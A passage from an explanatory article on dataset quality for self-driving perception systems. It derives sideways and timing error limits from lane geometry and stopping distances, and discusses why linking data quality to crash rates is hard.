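The same study also checked how well public datasets document the nine properties. KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo all have explicit evidence for correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness. For independence, KITTI has partial evidence and the other two have none, which is consistent with the overlap between training and test streets in nuScenes. The ratings measure how well a property is documented rather than the quality of the data, so nuScenes has explicit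 evidence for correctness even though its own software notes list scenes with wrong vehicle positions.

Maintenance is the hardest stage to sustain. Developers now run a loop in which cars report suspected mistakes, labelers correct them, and the team retrains the network and sends it back to the cars. Each round changes the dataset, so part of the evidence goes out of date. Abbaspour and colleagues call for faster safety assessments but don't offer a method.

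### Working one requirement backwards

A developer can derive a limit on sideways position error from the road instead of choosing a round number. A car 1.9 meters wide in the center of a 3.5-meter lane has 0.8 meters of free space on each side. If the detector places the car more than 0.8 meters too far to one side, its box crosses into the next lane, and a car following in that lane may brake unnecessarily. With an error in the other direction, a car blocking the lane ahead may appear to leave part of it free.

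The limit has to hold at about 100 meters. At 30 meters per second, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 meters per second squared needs 105 meters to stop.

At that distance, a sensor turned by 0.2 degrees shifts the box by 0.35 meters. Suppose the network has also learned a systematic sideways error of 0.2 meters from its labels. Random errors partly cancel when they combine, but both of these are constant and may point the same way, so a cautious developer adds them. The total is 0.55 meters, which leaves 0.25 of the 0.8 meters to cover the detector's own mistakes and the distance most drivers stray from the center of the lane.

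No lane line sets the limit on error along the direction of travel, so the developer has to choose a margin. Suppose the car plans to stop 2 meters behind a stationary truck, and the developer reserves 1 meter for variation in the brakes and the road. At 30 meters per second, a 20-millisecond timing offset shifts the truck's apparent position by 0.6 meters, which leaves 0.4 meters for label errors.

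| | Sideways, 100 m away | Lengthways, at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Total margin | 0.80 m | 2.00 m |
| Reserved for everything else | 0.25 m | 1.00 m |
| Assumed label error | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Left for the sensor | 0.35 m | 0.60 m |
| Resulting limit | 0.2 degrees | 20 milliseconds |

A realistic drift of half a degree shifts the box sideways by 0.87 meters, which uses up the whole margin even with perfect labels. The learned recalibration method BEVCALIB left an average error of 0.3 degrees on nuScenes, so it would not meet the 0.2-degree limit either. If the developer needed the same accuracy only up to 50 meters, the limit would double to 0.4 degrees, but the car would have to drive more slowly.

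The lengthways limit is less strict than it seems. If the timestamps are right, ego-motion compensation removes the shift of a stationary truck, so the 20 milliseconds apply only to the part of the offset that the software doesn't account for. The error also shrinks as the car slows, to 10 centimeters at 5 meters per second. A constant offset therefore has much the same effect as reacting 20 milliseconds late. A changing offset is worse, because a jump of 20 milliseconds between two measurements half a second apart makes the truck's calculated speed wrong by 1.2 meters per second.

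The developer also needs evidence for the label errors it assumes. It could park vehicles at surveyed positions, have its usual team label them, and compare the labels with the surveyed positions. If single labels scatter by 0.3 meters, averaging 900 of them measures any systematic shift to within about 2 centimeters. The developer should calculate this shift separately for each side of the road, because leftward errors on one side would cancel out rightward errors on the other. Parked vehicles don't reveal the scan-timing errors found in labels of fast traffic, so the test would also need moving vehicles with accurate satellite receivers.

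These limits apply to the labels and to the sensors of a working car. They don't apply to the choice of training recordings, because some late and misaligned data is useful for training.

### Does good data mean fewer crashes?

Nobody has shown that any measure of dataset quality predicts crash risk, so a developer could meet every limit in this budget and still not know whether its cars will crash less. The US agenda entry states that there is no uniform way to assess driving performance either, and NHTSA has yet to identify metrics that predict safety outcomes. The street tests with the Volkswagen Passat showed that even detection and driving performance are only loosely related.

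Crash statistics alone are unlikely to show soon whether better data makes a fleet safer. Suppose a fleet has one injury crash per million miles, and better data would cut that rate by 10 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 1,500 crashes in each of two otherwise identical fleets. Each fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles, more than five times the distance in Waymo's latest safety analysis.

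One reply is that a limit can be justified by its mechanism. For example, we can tell without crash data that a box shifted by 0.87 meters lies partly in the wrong lane. This argument works well for the limits in the budget, which rest on geometry, but not for a rule such as 10,000 images. It also shows only that a large error is dangerous in some situations, not how often those situations occur.

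Experiments can provide some of the evidence for a limit on angular error in sensor data. A developer can add errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 degrees to the same scenes, run the complete driving system in closed loop, and count the collisions and needless stops. If the count rises sharply when the error exceeds 0.2 degrees, the result supports a limit of 0.2 degrees without relying on crash records. The result holds for one version of one system, so the team has to repeat the test after retraining.

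The monitoring that the UN and EU rules require could eventually supply the remaining evidence. Hard braking and near misses are far more common than crashes, so within months a company could compare them with its records of calibration and timing faults. That comparison would link data faults to near misses, but the company would still have to show that its near misses predict crashes.
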